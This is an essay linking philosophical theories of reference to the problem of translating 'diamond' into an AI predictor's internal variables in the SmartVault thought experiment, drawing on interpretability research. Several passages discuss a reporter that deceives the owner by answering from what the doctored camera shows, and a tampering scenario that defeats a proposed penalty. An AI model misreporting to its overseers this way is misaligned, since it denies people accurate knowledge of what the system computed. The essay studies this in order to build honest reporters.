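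Thomasson imagines someone trying to name a new species of fish "baubleheads" when only seaweed and trash are beneath the boat. The attempt fails, even though the speaker is in causal contact with the seaweed and much else. Causal relations may help determine which thing a word refers to, but Thomasson argues that they can't determine whether it refers at all, because the speaker is always in contact with something, even if only their own tongue or the pollen in the air. "Baublehead" fails to refer because the speaker meant it to name a kind of creature, and there was no such creature beneath the boat.

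This intention gives the word a grounding condition that all or most of the samples belong to some one kind of animal. "Most" allows for the odd misidentified sample. Thomasson uses the grounding condition to derive what she calls a frame-level application condition, under which "baublehead" refers in a given situation only if the grounding condition has been met and the situation contains the same kind of animal as the original sample. Speakers can follow this rule without knowing which kind that is, because the world determines it.

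Devitt and Sterelny's sortal is something the namer thinks during a grounding, whereas Thomasson's conditions are rules that a community maintains. Competent speakers must be able to follow these rules but need not be able to state them, just as they follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. Some rules may be impossible to state in other words, since people learn certain basic words by being shown when to use them. Parents teach "dog" by applying it to some things and not to others, and by correcting the child's attempts.

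This makes the descriptive element easier to observe, because corrections are public, unlike a first namer's thoughts. It may also require more of borrowers, since Thomasson expects every competent speaker to have mastered the application conditions, while Devitt and Sterelny let people borrow a word without associating it with the correct category.

Thomasson's version is no better at selecting the level. A sample of fish belongs to a species, a family and an order, and each is "some kind of animal". This matters little for Thomasson's purpose, since whether baubleheads exist depends only on whether the word refers to some such kind, but a translator needs to know which kind. Jutronić similarly objects that Thomasson's approach doesn't specify exactly what the namer implicitly intends, which was the original qua problem.

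### Determinacy and reference failure

The two conditions on the description correspond to two reasons for holding a hybrid theory. According to Reinikainen, the description has to be non-trivial because it is meant to make reference determinate. Other hybrid theorists use different descriptions for this purpose. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, for example, describe an inner structure that helps to cause the sample's observed properties.

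The description has to be true because the theory is also meant to explain why some words fail to refer. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance they believed burning materials gave off. They were in contact with real flames and ash, so a pure causal theory seems to imply that the word referred to something, although most people now think it referred to nothing. According to the hybrid theory, the word failed to refer because the description was false.

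"Phlogiston" is weak evidence for a hybrid theory, though. A causal theorist can reply that chemists introduced it by description alone, as Le Verrier may have done with "Neptune". Reinikainen says roughly this about highly theoretical words. "Baublehead" is a better test because the speaker tries to name something on the spot. The case for determinacy is stronger still, since the qua problem arises even when the namer makes no mistake.

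### The unexplained part

Devitt and Sterelny present the hybrid theory with reservations. They object to the answer that the namer simply meant echidnas, but the same objection applies to their own answer. Thinking of something as an animal already involves a thought about animals, and the theory does not explain how thoughts come to be about anything, which philosophers call intentionality. It uses one case of intentionality to explain another, which leads to a regress if every sortal needs a further sortal.

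Jutronić considers this a serious problem for a project meant to explain intentionality. Papic observes that hybrid theories can be "a bitter compromise" for the philosophers who adopt them. Devitt and Sterelny concluded that the qua problem gives "ample motivation for us to look elsewhere" for what ultimately fixes reference. In 1990 Sterelny proposed adding a teleological element, so that a mental state's biological function partly determines what it represents, but he conceded that extending this to human beliefs and desires faces "the most appalling difficulties".

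The gap is less serious for someone who only wants to translate "diamond", because they can assume that "mineral" refers to minerals and use it as the sortal. They would still have to find what in the predictor corresponds to "mineral" before they could use it to select a variable for "diamond".

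## How many candidates the hybrid rule leaves in a finer-grained model

If a translator can already tell which of a predictor's variables concern stones, pictures or lamps, we can use the hybrid rule to search those variables and count how many candidates remain for a word such as "diamond". In a model that tracks isotopes or single atoms, the remaining candidates may differ only in cases that nobody has had to think about.

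### Finding diamond in a changed model

In early work on alignment, Yudkowsky asked how to program a system to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. Their system represents each carbon atom by the symbol 6, and they tell it to count the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. If a better model of physics has protons, neutrons and electrons but no 6s, the instruction applies to nothing in it, and the programmers need a replacement for the 6s.

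Yudkowsky suggested two ways to find one. The system could look for the causes of pictures of diamonds, much as in a causal theory of reference, or for whatever matches a description, as in descriptivism. His example of a description was, roughly, a thing made of six smaller things of each of three types, which joins with four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement.

Yudkowsky warned that either method might find several matches. A camera is as much a cause of a picture as the stone in front of it. The description may also be too narrow. Defining a carbon atom as six protons, six neutrons and six electrons covers only carbon-12. About one carbon atom in a hundred is carbon-13, which has a seventh neutron, so a strict search would treat every natural diamond as full of gaps.

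The essay *The Pointers Problem* poses the question more generally, as which functions of which variables in one model, if any, correspond to what another model infers from its observations. There is probably no such function for "ghost", but there should be one for "tree", since even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that studying one tree gives information about others.

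The hybrid rule uses causes and descriptions together. In the examples below, a candidate variable is a function that takes the values of the predictor's variables and returns yes or no. The rule filters the candidates in two stages:

1. The causal stage keeps a function if what it represents helped to cause the groundings, and if its answers match people's use of the word apart from occasional mistakes.
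2. The sortal stage then keeps a function only if the sortal is true of what it represents.

If one function remains, the translator uses it. If none remains, either the word has no referent or the predictor cannot represent it.

### An example with four variables

A very small model makes it possible to count the candidates exactly. Suppose a vault like the SmartVault holds one stone, either diamond or glass, which lies on the pedestal or on the floor. The camera works in the dark. The predictor has four yes/no variables:

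- A: something is on the pedestal
- B: the stone is diamond
- C: the camera shows diamond
- D: the lights are on

There are 16 possible states. People label a state "yes" if there is a diamond on the pedestal, so the correct label is "A and B". But they can label reliably only when the camera is accurate, which means that training covers just the 8 states in which B equals C. A function has to give an answer for all 16 states. The labels fix 8 of those answers and leave the other 8 open, so the number of functions that fit is:

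2⁸ = 256

For any state outside training, half of these functions return yes and half return no. The labels alone therefore provide no evidence about which answer is correct when a camera misreports the stone.

The causal stage reduces the 256 functions to 16. Turning the lights on or off never changes a label, so the lights are not among the label's causes, and a translator can drop every function whose answer depends on D. It can't also drop the functions that depend on C, because the stone affects the label through the camera, so B and C are both causes.

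A preference for simple functions narrows the candidates further. If the translator considers only functions of two variables, just two fit the labels, "A and B" and "A and C". They disagree in the 4 of the 16 states where the stone is on the pedestal and the camera image is wrong. In these states, the stone is either diamond that looks like glass or glass that looks like diamond, and the lights are either on or off. A stronger preference for simplicity would not separate the two functions, because they are equally simple. The translator should avoid "A and C", because it reports a diamond when a thief has left a piece of glass and doctored the picture.

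The sortal "concerns material objects only" admits A and B but excludes C, which concerns a picture. The only function of A and B that fits the labels is "A and B" itself, so the limit to two variables is no longer needed. This one statement about diamonds, though vague, is true and replaces eight further labels. It doesn't matter whether the lamps count as material objects. If D also passes, still only one function of A, B and D fits, because the training states include every combination of those three variables.

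This is harder than the example suggests. A camera is also a material object, and so is the screen that displays its picture. The sortal therefore has to describe only what the word stands for, a stone, and not everything involved when the variable has the value "yes". So "stone" would be a safer sortal than "material object". The example also specifies what each variable is about, which a real predictor would not do.

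Christiano and colleagues considered another way to exclude functions like "A and C", one that needs no sortal. A predictor computes what the camera will show only after it has computed what is in the room, so one could penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. But they found that this fails when a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, the predictor can already compute that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, although it has not yet computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalised for using late variables may then answer from the owner's future belief. The sortal would exclude that belief however early the predictor computed it.

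### Natural carbon and pure carbon-12

The sortal left one candidate partly because the predictor had a single variable for being diamond. Suppose instead that the predictor records the number of protons and neutrons in each atom and which atoms are bonded to each other. B must then be a function of very many variables, and there is more than one way to write it.

Carbon in nature is about 99% carbon-12, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13. If every diamond in training had this mix, at least two versions of B would fit the labels:

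- B₁: the stone is a lattice of carbon atoms.
- B₂: the stone is a lattice of carbon atoms in the natural mix of isotopes.

Only one of these two candidates includes a stone that someone has grown from pure carbon-12. The descriptions "material object", "stone" and "crystal" fit both candidates, so they can't decide between them. There are also many other candidates. "A lattice in which at least t per cent of the carbon is carbon-12" fits the labels for every value of t from zero up to the lowest share found in any training diamond. These kinds are nested, like echidnas and monotremes, but they form a continuous range.

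A more specific sortal might settle the matter. If people meant to name a chemical substance, and if a thing's elements and the way they bond determine which chemical substance it is, then B₁ is right. Philosophers of chemistry disagree about whether earlier speakers used words so definitely. Hendry holds that when eighteenth-century chemists used the name of an element, there was already a fact about exactly which things it covered. The electric charge of a thing's atomic nuclei determined whether the name covered it, although nobody knew this until the twentieth century. According to Hendry, this was because the chemists meant to name substances that could survive chemical change and be components of other substances. All isotopes of carbon have six protons and so the same nuclear charge, which would mean that "carbon" had covered all of them from the start.

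Joseph LaPorte takes the opposite view about water. *Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) describes his example of Deuterium Earth, a planet whose ocean consists of deuterium oxide, which is like ordinary water except that each hydrogen atom has an extra neutron. People now call deuterium oxide heavy water and count it as a kind of water. LaPorte thinks the word "water" was vague until people made it more precise by including deuterium oxide, so they did not discover that it was water. Massimi raises a difficulty for this account, but if LaPorte is right, people's past use of "diamond" may also have left open the choice between B₁ and B₂. In that case, no filter based on past use could make the choice.

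Carbon seems a better case for Hendry than hydrogen does. An extra neutron roughly doubles the mass of a hydrogen atom but adds only about 8% to that of a carbon-12 atom, so isotopes make less difference to how carbon behaves. It would be strange if "diamond" had covered only stones with one particular mix of isotopes that nobody could measure. Lewis offers an explanation for this reaction in a footnote to *Many, but almost one* (Lewis 1999). He holds that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be what a word refers to, and that the word refers to the more eligible candidate if speakers have done nothing to favour its rival. A lattice of carbon is a more natural category than a lattice with at least 98.7% carbon-12. But the hybrid rule does not include eligibility, so a translator who relies on eligibility has conceded that contact and a sortal were not enough.

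How often such a condition is needed depends on how close together the candidates are. *Meaning spaces*, an essay about whether scientific terms keep their reference when theories change, distinguishes sparse from dense spaces of possible meanings. It associates sparse spaces with scientific realism and dense ones with antirealism. Hendry's chemists would have had a sparse space, with carbon far from nitrogen and nothing in between. A predictor that can represent any proportion of isotopes has a dense space, even though it models the same stones.

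Yudkowsky asked whether a system built to make diamond would count carbon-14 as carbon, given that it has two more neutrons than carbon-12 but forms the same kinds of bonds. He compared this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone might know all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide whether to extend the word, and the concern that goes with it, to chimpanzees. On this view, the choice depends partly on what people want from the category. Raatikainen, in *Indeterminacy and reference*, similarly observes that words for everyday kinds may serve interests other than scientific ones, such as those of a craft or of cooking. For example, a laboratory that bought a diamond as a reference sample of natural carbon might care about its isotopes, while a jeweller would have no reason to.

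### Which atoms belong to the stone

Even if the translator settles on B₁, it must determine where the stone ends. Some atoms at a diamond's surface are coming loose, and others belong to a film of dirt that may also contain carbon. A candidate can include or exclude each questionable atom, so n such atoms give 2ⁿ candidates, or 1,024 for ten atoms.

Philosophers call this the problem of the many, which Peter Unger raised in 1980. In Lewis's version, a cat called Tibbles is shedding, and she is the only cat on the mat. If 1,000 of her hairs are so loose that it is questionable whether they are parts of her, then one cat-shaped thing includes all of those hairs, and for each hair there is another that lacks only that hair. These 1,001 things are equally good candidates for being Tibbles, and there are more if we also leave out combinations of hairs.

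No sortal can help here, because "cat" fits each of these things equally well. One reply is that they are only parcels of matter, and that the cat is a further thing they constitute. Lewis objects that the parcels have the size, shape and weight of a cat and even purr, so they are cats too, which makes 1,002 cats. He makes the same objection to the idea that Tibbles is a vague object and the others are precise versions of her.

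Lewis's preferred explanation is that people have never decided exactly which of these things the word "cat" applies to, and have been sensible not to. The indecision rarely matters. If someone says that a famous architect designed Fred's house, it makes no difference whether "house" includes the attached garage, as long as the architect designed both. Lewis handles the indecision with Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluations. A sentence is super-true if it is true on every way of making the missing decisions, super-false if it is false on every way, and otherwise neither. "There is one cat on the mat" is super-true, because every way of deciding picks exactly one candidate as the cat. But it is not super-true of any candidate that it is the cat. Lewis admits that this is peculiar but thinks we can learn to accept it.

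In Lewis's second answer, all the candidates are cats, but they overlap so much that they are almost one. *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014) prefers this answer to the first. The difference is small for a translator, since both answers explain why people can count one stone without having chosen its boundary.

Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, lists four published objections to the supervaluational solution. Neil McKinnon's bears most directly on translation: nobody, he objects, can give a plausible theory of which ways of making the missing decisions are acceptable. A translator needs such a theory too. The translator should accept a boundary that leaves out a loose atom and reject one that leaves out half the stone, but the hybrid rule does not specify how much a boundary may leave out.

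The problem of the many is less serious than the isotope problem because nearly every question an owner would ask has the same answer whichever candidate is chosen. Counting ten doubtful atoms as part of the stone doesn't change whether it is on the pedestal. But the choice between the two versions of B can change the answer to whether there is a diamond in the vault.

### Partial reference

A translator may not need exactly one candidate. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that some scientific terms have had no single determinate referent. His example, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the word "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. Field proposed that the word partially referred to both proper mass and relativistic mass, but determinately to neither.

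Proper mass, also called rest mass, does not depend on how fast a body is moving. Relativistic mass does. If m₀ is the proper mass, v the speed and c the speed of light, the relativistic mass is:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Newtonian physicists believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass stays the same when it speeds up. Relativistic mass fits the first belief and proper mass fits the second. Measurement would not have shown them which quantity they were talking about, because even at 30 kilometres per second, about the Earth's orbital speed, the two differ by only five parts in a billion. Physicists used the word "mass" successfully in the range where they had tried it, as people would use "diamond" successfully if every stone had the natural mix of isotopes.

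Devitt applied Field's idea to names, and Raatikainen notes that repeated groundings can make a word's reference more determinate over time. The reference of "mass" has also become more determinate, though more through changes in theory than through contact with samples. According to Vargas (2009), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, physicists seem to have been replacing relativistic mass with rest mass. If the vault's owner accepts several stones of pure carbon-12 as diamonds, those groundings would likewise rule out B₂.

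The theory needs a rule for sentences that contain a partially referring term. Gómez-Torrente (2021) explains in *Roads to anti-descriptivism (about reference fixing)* that such a sentence is true if it is true in the ordinary sense on every relevant way of assigning the term a referent. "A brick at rest has more mass than a feather at rest" passes this test, but "a body's mass stays the same when it speeds up" fails because it is false of relativistic mass.

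Gómez-Torrente considers this a technical trick when applied to names and words like "he", because speakers use such words for one thing at a time. If someone puts an arm around each of two friends and says "He is a friend I told you about", the remark sounds odd, even if it is true of both. Gómez-Torrente also argues that the theory is incoherent. It holds that when Marco Polo used "Madagascar", the name's reference was indeterminate between an island and part of the mainland. But the sentence "'Madagascar' determinately refers to some thing" is true whichever referent the name is assigned. The theory therefore contradicts itself by implying that the name has a determinate referent.

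These objections are serious for an account of what speakers mean, but they matter less for a translator that only has to determine when it is safe to answer a question about a stone. Such a translator can use the rule for questions about the vault and keep a separate record of how many candidates are left, so it never has to apply the rule to questions about reference. Gómez-Torrente makes a further point that does affect the translator. If one open possibility is that a word refers to nothing, then no ordinary statement using the word is true on that possibility, and the rule would never allow the translator to answer yes.

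Gómez-Torrente himself proposes instead that a word like "water" refers to a single vague kind, whose members are the things sufficiently similar in general composition to typical samples. "Diamond" would then have one referent, with unclear cases at its edges. This restores uniqueness only nominally, because the translator must still decide whether pure carbon-12 is sufficiently similar.

### Answering where the candidates agree

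The rule for partial reference suggests a policy for a reporter, which is to answer only when all the surviving candidates give the same answer, and otherwise to tell the owner that they differ. In the four-variable example, the effect depends on how many candidates the filter has left:

| Candidates left | States answered | States left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 functions that fit the labels | 8 | 8 |
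| The 16 that do not depend on the lights | 8 | 8 |
| "A and B" and "A and C" | 12 | 4 |
| "A and B" alone | 16 | 0 |

With 256 candidates, the reporter can answer only in the states it was trained on, where it was not needed. It becomes useful when there are only two candidates. The four states it then leaves unanswered are those in which something is on the pedestal and the camera is wrong about it. The reporter would not tell the owner whether the stone is real, but the lack of an answer would give the owner a reason to go and look.

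If the correct function is among the candidates, any answer they all give must be correct, because the correct function gives it too. This guarantee is the policy's main attraction, and it holds even if nobody can tell which candidate is correct. If several candidates are equally correct, as Field's view allows, a unanimous answer is correct according to each of them.

The guarantee fails if the search has missed the correct function, which is more likely in a finer-grained model. When the predictor has one variable for being diamond, "A and B" is as simple as "A and C". When being diamond is instead a function of trillions of atoms, "A and B" is much more complicated, while the picture may still have its own variable. A search restricted to simple functions would then discard "A and B" and keep "A and C". With only one candidate left, the owner would see no disagreement between candidates,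 and the reporter would confidently describe a piece of glass as a diamond. A sortal applied after the search could at least reject "A and C", but the reporter would then have no candidate and could not answer.

The opposite danger is that the reporter hardly ever answers. Suppose the training diamonds all had at least 98.8% carbon-12 and the next stone has 98.7%. Some candidates that set a minimum carbon-12 level will exclude it. A reporter that answers only when all candidates agree would then give no answer about an ordinary diamond, because of a difference no owner would care about. To avoid this, someone would have to remove the more artificial candidates beforehand, which again requires a theory of which ones are acceptable.

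The reporter could also ask which candidate is meant. Yudkowsky recommended this for diamonds, over having a system pursue a weighted mixture of all the matches as though it were merely unsure which was right. The number of questions needed depends on the kind of ambiguity. A yes/no question can at best halve the number of candidates, so reducing 256 to one takes at least eight questions. Eight are also enough in the four-variable example, one for each state outside training. Resolving n questionable atoms would take n questions, and the answers would be useless. For isotopes, one well-chosen question about a stone of pure carbon-12 might be enough.

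The people asked have to understand the question, though. As with the plastic strawberry, showing them the case would mislead them, so the reporter has to tell them that the stone is glass and the camera shows a diamond. It can do this only if it can already translate "glass". Those people may also be hard to identify once the model changes. Yudkowsky imagined a system that represents programmers as things made of carbon atoms and then adopts a physics that contains only quantum fields.

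It is also unclear what the owner's answer would establish. On Hendry's view, a chemist who says that pure carbon-12 counts as carbon is reporting what the word already covered, whereas LaPorte's view allows that the chemist may be making the word more precise. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* argued that the method of translation should depend on the person's preferences, since people have long experience of revising their concepts when something they valued turns out not to be part of the world. If so, the reporter should ask the owner what the stone is for as well as what the word "diamond" means.

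## From the thing named to the variable that represents it

A theory of reference links the word "diamond" to a kind of stone. A translator also has to link that kind of stone to something inside the machine:

word → thing in the world → variable in the predictor

The four-variable model of the vault assumed the link on the right, since it included a variable B for whether the stone is diamond. The hybrid rule depends on this assumption. Its sortal stage keeps a candidate only if the sortal is true of what the candidate represents, so a translator who doesn't know what the candidates represent can't apply that stage.

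The hybrid theory does not give the variable itself a referent. The variable has a causal connection to diamonds, because the predictor processed footage of them while a training algorithm adjusted its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes). But nobody introduced the variable for a sample that they thought of as a mineral, so it has no sortal, and the hybrid theory requires a sortal as well as causal contact. If the variable represents something definite anyway, another part of its history, or its role in the machine, must determine what kind of thing it represents.

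### Training in place of baptism

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism about AI content, the view that what a system's outputs are about depends partly on its environment and history, not only on its internal computations. They compare studying only the computations to examining the molecules of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applicants. An applicant called Lucie gets a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's calculations, but these don't answer her question. Cappelen and Dever think the number assesses her creditworthiness because of how people trained the network.

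Cappelen and Dever start from Kripke's picture, in which someone baptizes a thing and other speakers pass the name on. Neither step fits SmartCredit, which has never pointed at anything and has no intention to use a term as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever conclude that existing theories are too closely tied to human peculiarities, and look for a more abstract pattern that people and machines could share. In their version, training replaces baptism. Programmers label past cases "high risk" or "low risk", a scoring function measures how well the network's outputs match the labels, and an algorithm changes the weights to improve the score. This process anchors the outputs to the property of being high risk.

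As with baptism, more than one property may fit. Suppose a programmer called Pat mistakenly gives the label "high risk" to three people who repaid their loans. All the cases labelled "high risk" then share the property of being either high risk or one of those three people. On one version of the theory, training anchors SmartCredit to this shared property. On another, it anchors SmartCredit to the property that Pat intended the label to indicate. Pat's intention gives the more natural answer, but it plays much the same role as Devitt and Sterelny's sortal, except that it belongs to the labeller and not to the system whose outputs need a content.

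The scoring function can matter too. The Brier score penalizes the squared error in a probability, while the log-loss penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the right answer. If that probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises from 1.960 to 1.996, and the log-loss penalty (with base-10 logarithms) rises from 2 to 3. Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin. A theory based on the Brier score might then anchor it to being high risk, while one based on log-loss might anchor it to being either high risk or a bitcoin speculator.

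To choose between such theories, they adapt a principle of Timothy Williamson's and prefer the theory that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. The choice can depend on what the bank does with the outputs, for example whether it already refuses to lend to speculators. This seems acceptable for a credit score, which exists to guide the bank's decisions. It suits the SmartVault less well, because the owner wants to know what the predictor has computed, and that doesn't change with the owner's plans.

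Cappelen and Dever discuss only outputs and leave internal states for later work. In the SmartVault, training compares forecast footage with real footage. By analogy with SmartCredit, this would anchor the predictor's outputs to what the camera will show. But nobody labels the predictor's intermediate variables, so the analogy provides no anchor for them.

### Words that models take from people

A language model, a network that learns to predict text, outputs words that people already use to refer to things. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer too. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. The ants' tracks are not about anyone. Luke's message is about Peano, even though all he has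 read about Peano is one mistaken sentence, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

Sceptics object that a language model receives only strings of symbols, which can't connect it to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories of human use. Luke's word "Peano" refers even though he has no access to its history, so a model could also borrow the reference of the words it learned, provided that it belongs to the community that uses them. They don't claim to settle whether it does. One possible objection is that a speaker has to intend to use a word as the community does. They answer that in children this intention is at most implicit, and they leave open whether a model can have it.

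In their closing example, a person called Izzy grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer, so isolation from the world does not rule out reference. The example helps less with the question of membership, because Izzy is human and nobody would doubt that he has intentions.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives an account that doesn't require membership. It distinguishes basic reference, which only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce, from derivative reference, which a copy inherits from an original. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to him even if the photocopier made it by accident. Similarly, a program that copied single words at random from human texts would produce words that refer, though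 the resulting strings would not be meaningful sentences.

Unlike this program, language models write new sentences that make sense. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these sentences are meaningful because the models are causally sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible. Their evidence is that models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and that models trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish.

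Newly coined names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably no text in the training data used it for him. Its reference might instead come from the people who rated the model's answers in training, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the output. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each suggestion. For example, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the prompt.

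A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count novel names as some evidence that language models have such states, though they acknowledge that not all philosophers accept this view.

An internal variable is more like "Marion Starlight" than like "Shakespeare", because it forms during training and so can't inherit a referent from earlier human use. Interpretationism doesn't provide a referent either, since it attributes intentions to the model as a whole based on its behaviour, without identifying the variables involved.

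### Why the output word leaves the variable open

Even if "diamond" refers to diamonds in a model's answer, it doesn't follow that the internal variable that led to the answer represents diamonds. A remark by Lederman and Mahowald about photocopiers suggests why. A photocopy means the same thing whichever feature of the ink the machine responds to, as long as the machine reliably reproduces the words. Machines that work differently can produce copies with the same referent, so we can't infer how a machine works from what its copies refer to.

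The two SmartVault reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, learn "diamond" from the same people and the same labels. If the labellers' intention anchors the word, or if the reporters borrow it from the labellers, it refers to diamonds in both reporters' answers. When a thief has taken the diamond and doctored the picture, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. This is a false statement about the diamond, just as Luke's message was a false statement about Peano. But the answer comes from a variable that represents what a viewer would believe, so someone who traced the word back to that variable would translate "diamond" as the viewer's belief.

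Researchers can test more directly what a variable represents by trying to read the state of some thing from the network's activations, which are the values its units take for a given input. They can also change the activations and check whether the outputs change to match. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a network trained only to predict the next move in the board game Othello came to represent the state of the board. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) notes later work showing that researchers could edit this representation as well as read it. The editing test is important because a network may contain information that it does not use.

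Even when a variable passes both tests, it can be unclear which link in the causal chain it represents. The Othello network learned from records of games. If a record contained a mistake, the variable would presumably match the record and not the actual board, so it may represent the position that the record implies. That position differs from the one on the board only when the record is wrong, much as "what looks like diamond" differs from "diamond" only when the camera is wrong.

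### Dictionaries of different sizes

To search for variables, a translator also has to decide what counts as one. One common method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that re-expresses activations x as a longer list of units called latents, f(x), and then reconstructs an approximation x̂ from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and vectors b contain numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ sets most latents to zero. In its basic form, training minimizes the error in the reconstruction plus a penalty S for using many latents at once, where λ sets the weight of the penalty:

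loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The result is a dictionary of latents, many of which people can describe. One, for example, is active on text about Albert Einstein. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a model's true concepts. Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents are canonical, meaning that the list is unique and complete and none of its latents can be broken into smaller ones.

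They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They then moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had missed information. For instance, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the one with 768 had nothing similar. Other latents could replace those already in the smaller dictionary, because they carried much the same information in a different arrangement.

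Leask and colleagues illustrate one such rearrangement with coloured shapes. If there are three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The penalty favours the larger set because each coloured shape then needs only one active latent instead of two.

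A second autoencoder, trained on the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary, was used to test whether real latents are combinations too. It broke the Einstein latent down into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, another language model identified the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The decomposition is incomplete and explained only about 55% of the variance in the latents.

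These findings count against looking for a single latent that means "diamond", but less against the possibility of translation, because a candidate variable can be a function of several latents. In the coloured shapes example, the small dictionary has a latent for blue. With the large one, a translator can define blue as "blue circle, blue square or blue triangle". The two definitions pick out the same shapes so far but might differ on a blue star, just as the two versions of B differed on a diamond of pure carbon-12. The findings also don't show that a network has no canonical units. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether such units exist and suggest looking for them by other methods.

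### General concepts with holes in them

Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome fault by studying how dictionaries represent the first letters of words, where the correct answer is always clear. They also found that some concepts had simply split, as when one dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a lower-case "l" and an upper-case "L". Splitting is mostly harmless, because a translator can recombine the parts.

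Another dictionary, for Gemma 2 2B, had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It scored 0.81 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. But it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent specific to "short" was active instead. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less likely to give S as the first letter. After they removed only the part of this latent that carried "starts with S" information, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption, meaning that the specific latent represented "starts with S" for that word in place of the general one.

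The penalty for using many latents causes absorption. Since "short" always starts with S, one latent can represent both the word and its first letter, with a smaller penalty than using two. In artificial data with four known features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

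Sortals have this relation to the things they apply to. Every diamond is a mineral, so a latent for "mineral" might not activate on diamonds. A translator who used that latent to apply the sortal would reject the correct candidate for "diamond". The hybrid rule allows occasional mistakes, which could make this worse, because the translator might dismiss a systematic gap as noise.

The dictionary may be dividing "starts with S" even though the network itself has a single counterpart for it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled words, and it found a single direction in the activations that tracked first letters better than any dictionary's latents did. Both the "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent contributed to this direction. But finding it required reliable labels, which are easy to get for first letters but not for vaults with doctored cameras.

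### Individual neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because a network's neurons seemed too confusing to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026 several groups reconsidered this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder latents do. The same model therefore has at least two sparse vocabularies, and sparsity alone gives a translator no reason to prefer either.

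In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. In a critical post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai summarizes Cammarata as claiming that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of Leask's co-authors, disputes Cammarata's view, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

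*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In one model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai applied the same limit on error to 23 models. For each piece of text, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A translator would therefore have more active neurons to sort through in a larger model, although the result doesn't show how many of them are used for any one concept.

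Even if nearly every neuron represents only one concept, many neurons could represent the same concept or share it between them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report findings from Anthropic that fit this picture. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could still interpret them, but no single neuron corresponded to the fact itself.

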